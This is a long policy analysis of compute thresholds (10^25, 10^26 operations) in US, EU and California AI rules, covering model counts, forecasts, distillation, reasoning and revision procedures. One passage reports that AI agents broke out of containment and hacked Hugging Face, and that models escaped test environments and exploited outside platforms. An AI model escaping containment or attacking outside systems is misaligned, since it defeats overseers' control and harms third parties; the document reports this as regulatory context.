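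In the best-known call for a halt, a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, but it gave no operation count. Two years later the institute's head, Anthony Aguirre, proposed a longer-lasting limit in the essay *Keep the Future Human*, with caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. The training cap is ten times the American reporting threshold. It would allow existing models and block much larger ones, which fits Aguirre's aim of keeping useful AI tools while preventing systems that could replace or overpower people.

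The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, wants a much lower limit. Its draft international agreement of November 2025 would ban training above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and require monitoring above 10^22. The institute's researchers set the ban well below the compute used for the largest existing models to leave a margin for better algorithms, which they expect to produce more capable systems from the same compute.

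These two caps differ by a factor of a thousand, mostly because Aguirre and the institute accept different levels of risk. Aguirre assumes that the models of early 2025 were tolerable and that models trained with somewhat more compute would be too. The institute's limit would prohibit repeating the training of models that hundreds of millions of people were already using.

Other proposals describe the AI they cover in words rather than by training compute. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban "artificial superintelligence" and create a Cabinet-level AI department (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such a ban targets the danger directly, but a developer would need to know before training whether a model would qualify.

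### Why drafters copied

The best-documented reason for reusing the numbers is consistency with other rules. Commerce said it included the order's technical conditions because the order directed it to. Companies and other commenters asked Treasury to match the order, and Treasury cited the order when it chose compute as its measure. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want one national standard to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Adopting the threshold that the largest states already use makes that easier, though the sponsors do not give this as their reason for choosing 10^26.

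Legislators probably also copied because suitable wording already existed. Few people in a state legislature could decide whether integer operations should count, and the order had dealt with that question. The evidence for this is the repeated wording, including the "e.g." that New York's first version kept from Commerce's text. It would be an odd thing to write in a statute from scratch, since it leaves open which other operations might count. No drafter explains the choice in the documents discussed here.

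CSIS emphasises that many of the same people worked on the different texts. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another group working on the code and co-wrote California's report on frontier AI policy. State lawmakers coordinated their bills, several civil society groups took part in both the United States and Europe, and mostly the same companies commented in each place.

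This overlap is well documented, but its effect on the number is not. Bommasani and colleagues advised California against using training compute alone, but Wiener's next draft still used only compute. Shared advisers may better explain why the laws all call for published safety frameworks than why 10^26 was chosen. CSIS also says that the order's threshold became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. That fits the Council's draft of November 2023, but the negotiators settled on 10^25, a tenth of the order's threshold.

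A simpler explanation is that nobody offered a better measure that was ready to use. One commenter told Treasury that compute had limitations but was easier to administer than the alternatives. Treasury acknowledged that better benchmarks of ability might appear and said it would consider them later. Sexton finds that laws still most commonly define frontier models by compute.

### The same number with different duties

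Laws and drafts that copied the order's figure did not necessarily copy its requirements. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed quarterly reports under one rule and an export licence under another. The table quotes the wording where it helps show which earlier text a figure came from.

| Text | Threshold | What it would trigger or triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce reporting rule, 2024 | "10^26 computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" | Quarterly reports to the government | Never completed |
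| Treasury investment rule, 2024 | 10^23; 10^25; 10^24 for biological data | Notification at the lowest figure, prohibition of investments at the others | In the code in February 2026 |
| Commerce export rule, 2025 | "10^26 or more 'operations'" | Export licence for parameters | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Federal evaluation before release | Not enacted |
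| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | "10^26 computational operations (e.g., integer or floating-point operations)" and $100 million | Safety protocol, incident reports | Replaced by amendments |
| RAISE Act, amended | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | "10^26 integer or floating-point operations" | Risk framework, independent audits, incident reports | In committee when introduced in July 2026 |
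| Michigan HB 4668 | $5 million per model and $100 million a year | Safety framework, independent audits | Under discussion in June 2026 |
| South Korea's decree | 10^26 operations, with further conditions | Risk assessment and reduction | In force |

Even similar state laws differ in their details. CSIS reports that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California and Illinois generally allow 15 days. All three shorten the limit to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Illinois requires an outside evaluation of models, while California asks developers only to disclose whether they had one. California protects employees who report dangers, but New York removed similar protections from its bill.

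The state laws kept much of the order's list of possible harms. All the American state bills that CSIS compares cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and most of the newer ones also include loss of human control, which resembles the order's third example. But the laws moved these harms out of the definition of the model. In California's law and the FRONTIER Act, a foundation model qualifies as a frontier model by size alone, and the harms are listed separately as things its developer must look for.

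The export rule kept less of the order. It covered a model's parameters based on the compute used to train it, and focused mainly on which country would receive them. It required a licence for models above 10^26 whether or not they had dangerous abilities, and for none below it. Treasury, by contrast, kept the order's way of measuring models but chose its own figures for a different problem, American money and expertise helping Chinese developers.

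## How the set of models above a fixed number changes

The laws and bills that copied the 10^26 threshold use a figure from 2023, when no known model had reached it. Developers have since spent more on training and bought better chips, so models that are no longer among the most advanced also cross it. Better training methods also give models below the threshold abilities that once took far more computing. The growing number of models above the threshold is mainly a problem for laws aimed at the most advanced models of the moment, such as the EU's. The 10^26 figure was meant to mark an absolute level of danger, and for laws with that aim, the bigger problem is that models below the threshold are becoming more capable.

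### Spending and chips

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a page the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The page also reports that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and that chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2, close to the growth in compute. Most of the increase therefore comes from companies spending more, and a smaller part from each dollar buying more operations.

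The richest companies cross a threshold by spending more, and others follow as computing gets cheaper. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre (2024) projected that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost $155 million in 2024 and $30 million in 2029, assuming that chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. At Epoch's more recent rate, a doubling every 1.7 years, the 2029 cost would be about $20 million. Scharre concluded that only a few organisations could train such a model during the 2020s.

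Reaching the European threshold costs a tenth as much as reaching the American one. In March 2024 Clark said that probably very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many companies, including Mistral in France, had spent more than $10 million. Clark predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected when it drafted the law.

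### Counts and forecasts

That prediction held up well. Epoch AI's list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from twelve developers. The Future Society had counted two such models in late 2023, one of them unconfirmed. Besides the best-known AI companies, the list includes the chipmaker Nvidia, China's Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. It also includes Mistral Large, at 1.1 × 10^25 operations, a figure Epoch estimated from the model's reported cost.

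Two of the 33 models had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26. xAI's Grok-3 was clearly above it, at 4.6 × 10^26. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was estimated at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch calls that estimate speculative and thinks the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. Eight models have no estimate, and Epoch includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Nine others have estimates below 2 × 10^25, so a moderate error could mean they are actually below 10^25. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but can't rule out.

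When a developer discloses too little about a language model, Epoch often estimates the model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

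Some of those errors can change the count. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have put it above the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0 × 10^24, and the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24. Estimates based on scores are too high for models trained by unusually efficient methods. Epoch limits the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but better methods can still inflate the count.

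Secondary reports for 2026 disagree. The company blog Tech Jacks Solutions, citing an update from Epoch, reported that the number of models above 10^25 rose from 12 to 30 between 20 April and 2 May 2026. Eighteen models are very unlikely to have passed the threshold in twelve days, and Epoch's list already had more than 30 the year before. The blog acknowledges that revised accounting may explain the jump. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

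Kumar and Manning published a forecast in April 2025, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) followed a month later. The table shows their figures alongside the earlier counts. Kumar and Manning's bracketed ranges are statistical intervals, while Epoch's are the results of a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| Date | Count or forecast | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Source |
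|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Count | 2, one unconfirmed | 0 | The Future Society |
| Mid-2025 | Count | 33, and 22 more possible | 2, one speculative | Epoch AI |
| Start of 2026 | Forecast | Not given | 10 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | Forecast | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | Kumar and Manning |
| Start of 2027 | Forecast | Not given | About 30 (10 to 80) | Epoch AI |
| End of 2028 | Forecast | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 | Kumar and Manning |
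| Start of 2030 | Forecast | Not given | 235 (61 to 528) | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI begins its forecast by calculating the size of the largest training run in each future year from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below that maximum much as it was between 2010 and 2024. Finally, it multiplies this distribution by the expected number of notable models, those that are widely used, highly cited, historically important or the best at something. A base model and the versions developed from it, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, count as one model.

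In the median scenario, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run grows by only 11% a year. The count above 10^26 still rises from 10 to 235 in four years, because the largest runs keep growing while the threshold stays fixed. By 2030, a model trained with 10^26 operations is of average size among notable models. In the conservative scenario, investment in the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year are near the frontier, but 61 models still pass 10^26.

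So far, models seem to have crossed 10^26 more slowly than forecast. Scharre projected the first crossing for early 2024, but warned that the date would depend on a few companies' plans. Grok-3, the first model that Epoch estimates to be above the line, came out in February 2025. Epoch's forecast of ten such models by the start of 2026 also looks high, since Sexton later said that only a handful were thought to have passed 10^26. However, developers rarely publish their training compute, so there may be more.

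### The same ability from less compute

Training methods improve through better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient ways of adjusting parameters. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor *r* each year, an ability that took *C* operations at the start takes

*C* / *r*^*t*

operations after *t* years. With *r* = 3, what took 10^26 operations in late 2023 takes 10^26 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 three years later. A developer could then match the models that President Biden's order was written to catch while using barely a third of the EU's threshold and less than a twenty-fifth of California's.

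Threefold a year is a middling estimate. Scharre used a halving time of 8.4 months for language models (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 13 months), or a factor of about 2.7 a year. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that existing estimates ranged from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The differences between these estimates compound each year.

| Yearly factor | Compute needed after three years for what took 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
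|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (lowest) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 2.7 (Scharre) | 5.1 × 10^24 | 2.3 years |
| 3 (worked example) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 (highest) | 6.7 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

After three years, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about 26. At the lowest rate of efficiency improvement, a model trained in late 2026 to match a 10^26 model from late 2023 would still be above the European threshold of 10^25. At the highest rate, it would be below even the 10^24 threshold that Bas and The Future Society recommended in 2023.

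The training compute needed to reach a given ability probably falls at different rates for different abilities. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level and task. Those prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition, so they don't show how fast the training compute needed falls. But they suggest that progress on one task is a poor guide to progress on another, so a regulator worried about biological weapons would need the rate for biology.

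Cheaper chips and better training methods together lower the cost of reaching a given level of ability much faster than cheaper chips alone. Scharre projected that matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. A company that could not have afforded to train the original model might then be able to reproduce its abilities using far less compute than the threshold.

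Better training methods also make a model just above the threshold more capable over time. If methods improve threefold each year, 10^25 operations in late 2026 achieve what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in late 2023, about 13 times GPT-4's estimated compute. The EU's category now includes many second-rank models, as critics say, but each of them, if competently trained, should be more capable than GPT-4, which the Commission expressly wanted to cover. Whether the category has become too wide depends on whether GPT-4's abilities were dangerous or only unfamiliar.

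Scharre's report described the capabilities and risks of 10^26 models as entirely unknown and explained the American threshold as a response to that lack of information. If such models proved dangerous, the threshold might have to fall as methods improved, but if they proved harmless, their spread might not matter. Scharre also saw a case for keeping the threshold fixed. Leading models were expected to reach 10^28 operations by the late 2020s, and it would be about five more years before anyone could match them with 10^26. Until then, a fixed threshold would still apply to anyone reproducing them.

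### Distillation and thinking time

A developer can also improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute, such as distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Ordinary text gives the student only the word that came next, but a teacher can provide a probability for every possible next word, or full solutions to problems for which the internet has only answers. The student therefore learns more from each operation, and the compute-intensive search for a good solution method has already taken place in the teacher.

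DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how large the effect can be. It trained several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its R1 model. One of these models, based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it with extensive reinforcement learning and no teacher model.

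If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took the 32-billion-parameter student about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. Alibaba had trained the base model on about 18 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The finished student was well below both thresholds, unless a law also counted the teacher's compute.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer used a teacher model to train another. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI relies on a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. Without such a statement, a strong model with a low training-compute total could result from better methods or from a much larger model that the company never released.

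The training total also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers. A "reasoning" model writes many intermediate steps, checks some of them and may start again before replying. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model using 30 billion parameters needs about 1.8 × 10^13 operations to write 300 tokens and 1.8 × 10^15 to write 30,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one could not, although the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

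The training-compute total includes some of the compute that makes reasoning models better, because developers use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason. Still, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark results suggests that capability now tracks training compute less closely. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch's long-run trend for training compute is steady growth of fivefold a year.

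Small models benefit as well. Epoch AI considers OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini likely to be below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations because of their size, and places the full o1 and o3 above it. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, o4-mini scored higher on the same mathematics examination, so the weaker model on that task was probably the one above the threshold. Small reasoning models do relatively well at mathematics, though, and o3 was better on many questions that needed broad knowledge.

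Reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to estimate training compute. Epoch does not use benchmark scores to estimate it for reasoning models, because a high score may come from a large training run or from long reasoning.

### How large were the leading models of 2026?

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a proposed safety threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that it would burden small developers because leading models used about 10^27, a hundred times the threshold. A few days later, in December, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models of that year had used less than 10^26.

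Both statements can be true. "Most" Claude models may exclude the largest ones, and Sacks may have meant other companies' models. The two may also have counted compute differently, since including discarded attempts in reinforcement learning can raise the total considerably. But if Sacks's figure describes leading models in general, it fits poorly with the fact that a leading developer trained most of its models with less than a tenth of that amount. McCandlish was speaking about the company's own models, while EconoTimes gives no source for the 10^27 figure.

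In an undated summary, Epoch AI names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26, half of Sacks's figure. If training compute grew fivefold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023, the largest run would be about 5 × 10^26 in March 2025, close to the estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4, and about 8 × 10^27 by late November 2026. Either the largest runs have fallen behind this trend or developers have not disclosed the runs that kept up with it.

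In 2025 Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a passage reproduced by the software developer Willison. The company added that future models would be much bigger. Epoch estimates that Sonnet 3.7 was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 operations, so a successor could use more than twice as much compute and still fall below California's threshold of 10^26.

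McCandlish's statement matters more for SB 53 than for the EU's law. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU, but it would not be a "frontier model" in California, so Anthropic would not have to publish the report that SB 53 requires for each new frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold. It supported SB 53 and publishes safety reports anyway, but a less willing company could lawfully publish nothing about such a model.

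In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold may have been 10^26 operations or the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which also depends on the kind of harm. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), which announced the state's review of its AI safety rules in November, refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but it does not mention how much compute those models had used.

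### Hooker's case against the thresholds

Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 critique that the relationship between compute and ability was too unstable to write into law. Much of her evidence comes from small models that outperformed larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024 with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, released seven months earlier with 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23, also with 8 billion parameters, beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker found the same pattern on a public leaderboard of open models, where the best small models overtook more and more large ones.

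Hooker attributed this to what the operation count leaves out. Removing duplicates and low-quality text from the training data lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens. Further training on human preferences, access to search engines and other tools, and prompting a model to work step by step all improve performance with little or no extra training compute. A new architecture can also change the relation between compute and performance, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did after 2017. Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that the relation observed with one generation of methods will hold for the next.

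Hooker also questioned the scaling laws, since they predict average loss and not the particular abilities that worry regulators. In 2024 no publicly known model had reached 10^26, so the American threshold was based on a forecast about models that nobody had examined.

The comparisons between small and large models are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them compare parameters and ignore the amount of training data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24, somewhat more than the 2.78 × 10^24 in the table that Bas reproduced. Llama 3 8B therefore used about a fifth as much compute as Falcon 180B, with less than a twentieth of the parameters. BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.9 × 10^23 operations. Llama 3 8B used nearly twice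 as much compute, though BLOOM had more than twenty times as many parameters.

A fivefold saving in seven months is equivalent to more than fifteenfold in a year, far above the highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Epoch reports. But Falcon 180B was not especially efficient for its time, and comparing a good new model with a mediocre old one exaggerates the trend. Hooker's examples show that compute is an unreliable way to rank individual models. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the models trained with the most compute are, as a group, more capable than the rest, and Epoch's benchmark curves support that claim, which defenders of thresholds rely on.

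### How far the first-filter reply holds

Heim and Koessler accept most of the facts in Hooker's case. They reply that compute should serve only as an initial filter that triggers a closer look at the model, a position Kumar and Manning also summarise. Heim and Koessler expect regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

The closer look is a good way to handle the growing number of models above a threshold. If 77 models exceed 10^25 at the end of 2026, as in Kumar and Manning's median forecast, regulators can use it to clear the harmless ones. But this takes time and staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026, so each would have about two models to review, and the number of models would grow every year. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either expand their capacity or raise the threshold.

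The reply is weaker for capable models below the threshold. The second stage can correct a false alarm from the first, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never reaches the second stage. Missing a dangerous model is therefore much worse for this kind of filter than flagging a harmless one. Better methods, distillation and longer reasoning make misses more likely.

Defenders of thresholds can answer that the largest models usually show a new ability first. Regulators would then discover the danger in a model above the line and have some time before smaller models caught up. If the ability first appears at *C* operations and the threshold is *T*, that time is

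*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln *r*

years, where *r* is again the yearly factor by which the necessary compute falls. For an ability that first appears at 10^27 operations, a threshold of 10^26 gives a little over two years' warning if *r* is 3. With Epoch's lowest and highest rates, the warning lasts 3.9 years or 1.4 years. A company with access to the larger model could shorten it greatly by distillation.

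That would be enough time for tests and perhaps for an amendment to the law. But the formula yields no warning time when *C* is below *T*. McCandlish's statement makes this plausible for 10^26, because most of Anthropic's models in 2026 were below that threshold, and a leading developer's models can be the first to acquire a dangerous ability. Some of those models could have learned from larger ones inside the company. Anthropic would then have had early notice, but regulators would have had it only if Anthropic reported what it found.

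The same case is less of a problem at 10^25 because a leading developer's main models are much more likely to exceed that threshold. The Commission can also individually classify a model that the threshold misses. But this depends on someone noticing the model after release, so regulators lose the early warning that made compute attractive as a criterion. California has no equivalent procedure, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, regardless of its test results, until its developer trains it further or the legislature changes the law.

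## How the numbers are revised

Only the legislature can change California's threshold. Other measures assigned this power to bodies that can act faster. President Biden's executive order gave it to a cabinet secretary, the EU's AI Act gives it to the European Commission, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given it to a state agency. None of these bodies is known to have changed a threshold.

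### Four procedures

| Text | Who starts a change | Who can block it | How long it takes | Has anyone used it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other officials | The president | No deadline | No; the department proposed keeping 10^26 and never finished its rule |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | European Parliament or Council | Three to six months once the Commission has acted | Not by April 2026 |
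| SB 1047 | Government Operations Agency | Board of Frontier Models | Yearly, with the first update due by 1 January 2027 | No, because of the veto |
| SB 53 | Department of Technology recommends; a legislator introduces a bill | Either house, or the governor | Usually about a year after the recommendation | First recommendation due by 1 January 2027 |

The Secretary of Commerce had the most freedom to revise the threshold, because the secretary had to consult colleagues but did not need their consent. JOLT Digest notes that the order's thresholds were meant to be temporary. Even so, the department took more than ten months to propose a rule, and its proposal kept 10^26. President Trump then rescinded the order, which ended both the threshold and the secretary's power to revise it.

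In the EU, the Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, Parliament and the Council then have three months to reject the change, though they cannot rewrite it. Either can extend that period by another three months.

SB 1047 would have required new figures every year, but under the final text in AGORA, the original definition would have stayed in force until the agency adopted a regulation. The Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve any regulation, so a divided board could have kept the 10^26 threshold in place indefinitely.

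SB 53's procedure is the slowest. California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass as urgent measures with a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A recommendation delivered on 1 January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest, 19 months after the department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3^(19/12) ≈ 5.7 over those 19 months.

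Bills in Congress also differ in how their thresholds could be revised. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition would need a joint resolution. The FRONTIER Act would let its implementing office review and change the thresholds, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The Act's sponsors took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill. That is fast for Congress, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, but it was only the first step towards a law.

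Under all four procedures in the table, the threshold stays the same unless someone acts to change it. Over time, an unchanged threshold tightens the EU law, because it covers more second-rank models, and loosens California's, because it misses more capable ones.

### The European review

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the latest technology, as Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* explains. That piece dates from spring 2025, a few months after the release of DeepSeek-R1.

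Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Pinsent Masons that officials had noticed that many models had probably passed 10^25 and that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". Raising the threshold would exclude ageing models but leave efficient ones even further below it, and lowering it enough to include the efficient ones would also bring in many more ordinary models. Regnier said the Commission should adjust the figure over time and supplement it with benchmarks, and that the AI Office could already classify a model by its capabilities.

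Pinsent Masons thought a higher threshold would suit the political climate at the time. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had criticised the extra rules for general-purpose models, US Vice President JD Vance had called European regulation paralysing, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape. The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, was studying how to classify models with systemic risk.

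By July, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Both governments had resisted binding rules for these models in 2023. Even a small increase could matter to the French company Mistral, because Epoch AI estimated Mistral Large's training compute at barely above 10^25 FLOP. A tenfold increase would have put nearly every model on Epoch's mid-2025 list below the threshold.

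Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebuttal. The Act already lets a developer argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk, so they presumably wanted an easier or more general procedure. Such a procedure would make an outdated threshold less of a burden by letting developers of harmless models leave the category, but it would not address dangerous models below the threshold.

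The Commission planned to brief member states at the European AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law. It could do this because a delegated act needs no new legislation, and doing so would have kept the threshold out of a much larger negotiation.

In April 2026, four months before its enforcement powers began, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. Bertuzzi saw this as an early test of whether the law could keep up with the market while remaining predictable for companies. The procedure can't explain the delay, because Parliament and the Council have at most six months to object, and the Commission had been discussing the question for about a year without submitting a change for them to review.

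The Commission may have left the threshold at 10^25 for now because moving it in either direction would be hard to justify. Raising it to 10^26 would exempt models more capable than GPT-4, which the Commission had expressly wanted to cover in 2023. Lowering it would give the Commission's small staff more models to supervise.

### California's first review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to consider three definitions and gives it a goal for each. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to companies that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. The first goal is a reason to raise the 10^26 threshold as the largest training runs grow, even if models below it become dangerous. In its findings, the legislature leaves dangerous models behind the frontier to "additional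 legislation".

The California Department of Technology must also consider whether developers can tell early that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check. Developers can estimate training compute early and determine it reasonably simply, but outsiders have difficulty checking it. A company's revenue meets all three criteria well if the company publishes audited accounts, but it gives no information about the company's models. Outsiders can test a released model's abilities, but the developer won't know the result before training.

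If Congress or a federal agency adopts a definition in a law or regulation, the department must align its recommendation with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow. Under the FRONTIER Act, that definition would use 10^26. Executive Order 14409's classified cyber tests are a poor model for California because a developer could not predict whether its model would be covered, and outsiders could not check the result. An executive order also may not count as a law or regulation.

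Other bodies also advise the state on the scope of its rules. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered agencies to recommend stronger safety measures, and *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* followed two months later. According to the governor, it recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends letting the state order emergency shutdowns and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

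The governor's recommendations include no new compute threshold, but they refer to "all AI companies", not only developers who have trained a model above 10^26. Taken literally, that phrase would cover a start-up that fine-tunes a small model. If legislators adopted it, every AI company would have some duties regardless of how much compute it used, though the heaviest duties could still depend on compute.

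*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published eight days earlier, stays closer to the existing law. It describes the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It argues that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence for later policy by having companies disclose how they manage risks and public bodies check those disclosures.

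The compute threshold limits that evidence. A company that has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations has no duty under SB 53 to publish a report or disclose incidents. The state will therefore learn least from the law about models just below the threshold, which it needs to study to find out whether 10^26 is too high. Anyone reviewing the figure will have to rely on voluntary disclosures, outside tests and news of accidents.

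### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic has proposed a threshold one-tenth of California's, but only for large companies. Its position has changed. In July 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested financial tests, such as annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Two months later, the company endorsed California's SB 53. According to JOLT Digest, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" and warned that the law might miss some powerful models.

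Anthropic (2026) set out the lower threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A developer would be covered only if

C > 10^25 and (R > $500 million or S > $1 billion)

where C is the operations needed to train its models, R its annual revenue from AI, and S its annual spending on AI research and development. The revenue figure would rise with inflation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the same rule.

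The company says it chose these criteria based on its current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. It is concerned about biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It doesn't show how it arrived at 10^25. A later statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish suggests a practical reason, since a threshold of 10^26 would have left out most of the Claude models of 2026.

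The financial tests would exclude far more companies than the compute test. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, so a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for about 70 such runs a year. Few companies that meet the spending threshold would be exempt because their models used too little compute, unless they had chosen not to train large general models.

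On 16 October 2026, Politico published the confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. David Sacks, the former Trump administration adviser, objected the next day that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. On 30 November he added that large companies could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes.

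This objection is wrong about the June framework, which would exempt a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending, however large its models were. The draft bill has a broader definition, although an Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) reports that the draft bill defines a "frontier developer" as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^25 operations. Like SB 53, the draft bill has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test.

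The table applies the definitions to three invented companies, one of them before and after a larger training run.

| Company | Covered by the June framework? | "Frontier developer" in the draft bill? | "Frontier developer" in SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a model of 2 × 10^25 operations, $50 million in revenue and $200 million in AI research | No | Yes | No |
| The same start-up after a run of 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
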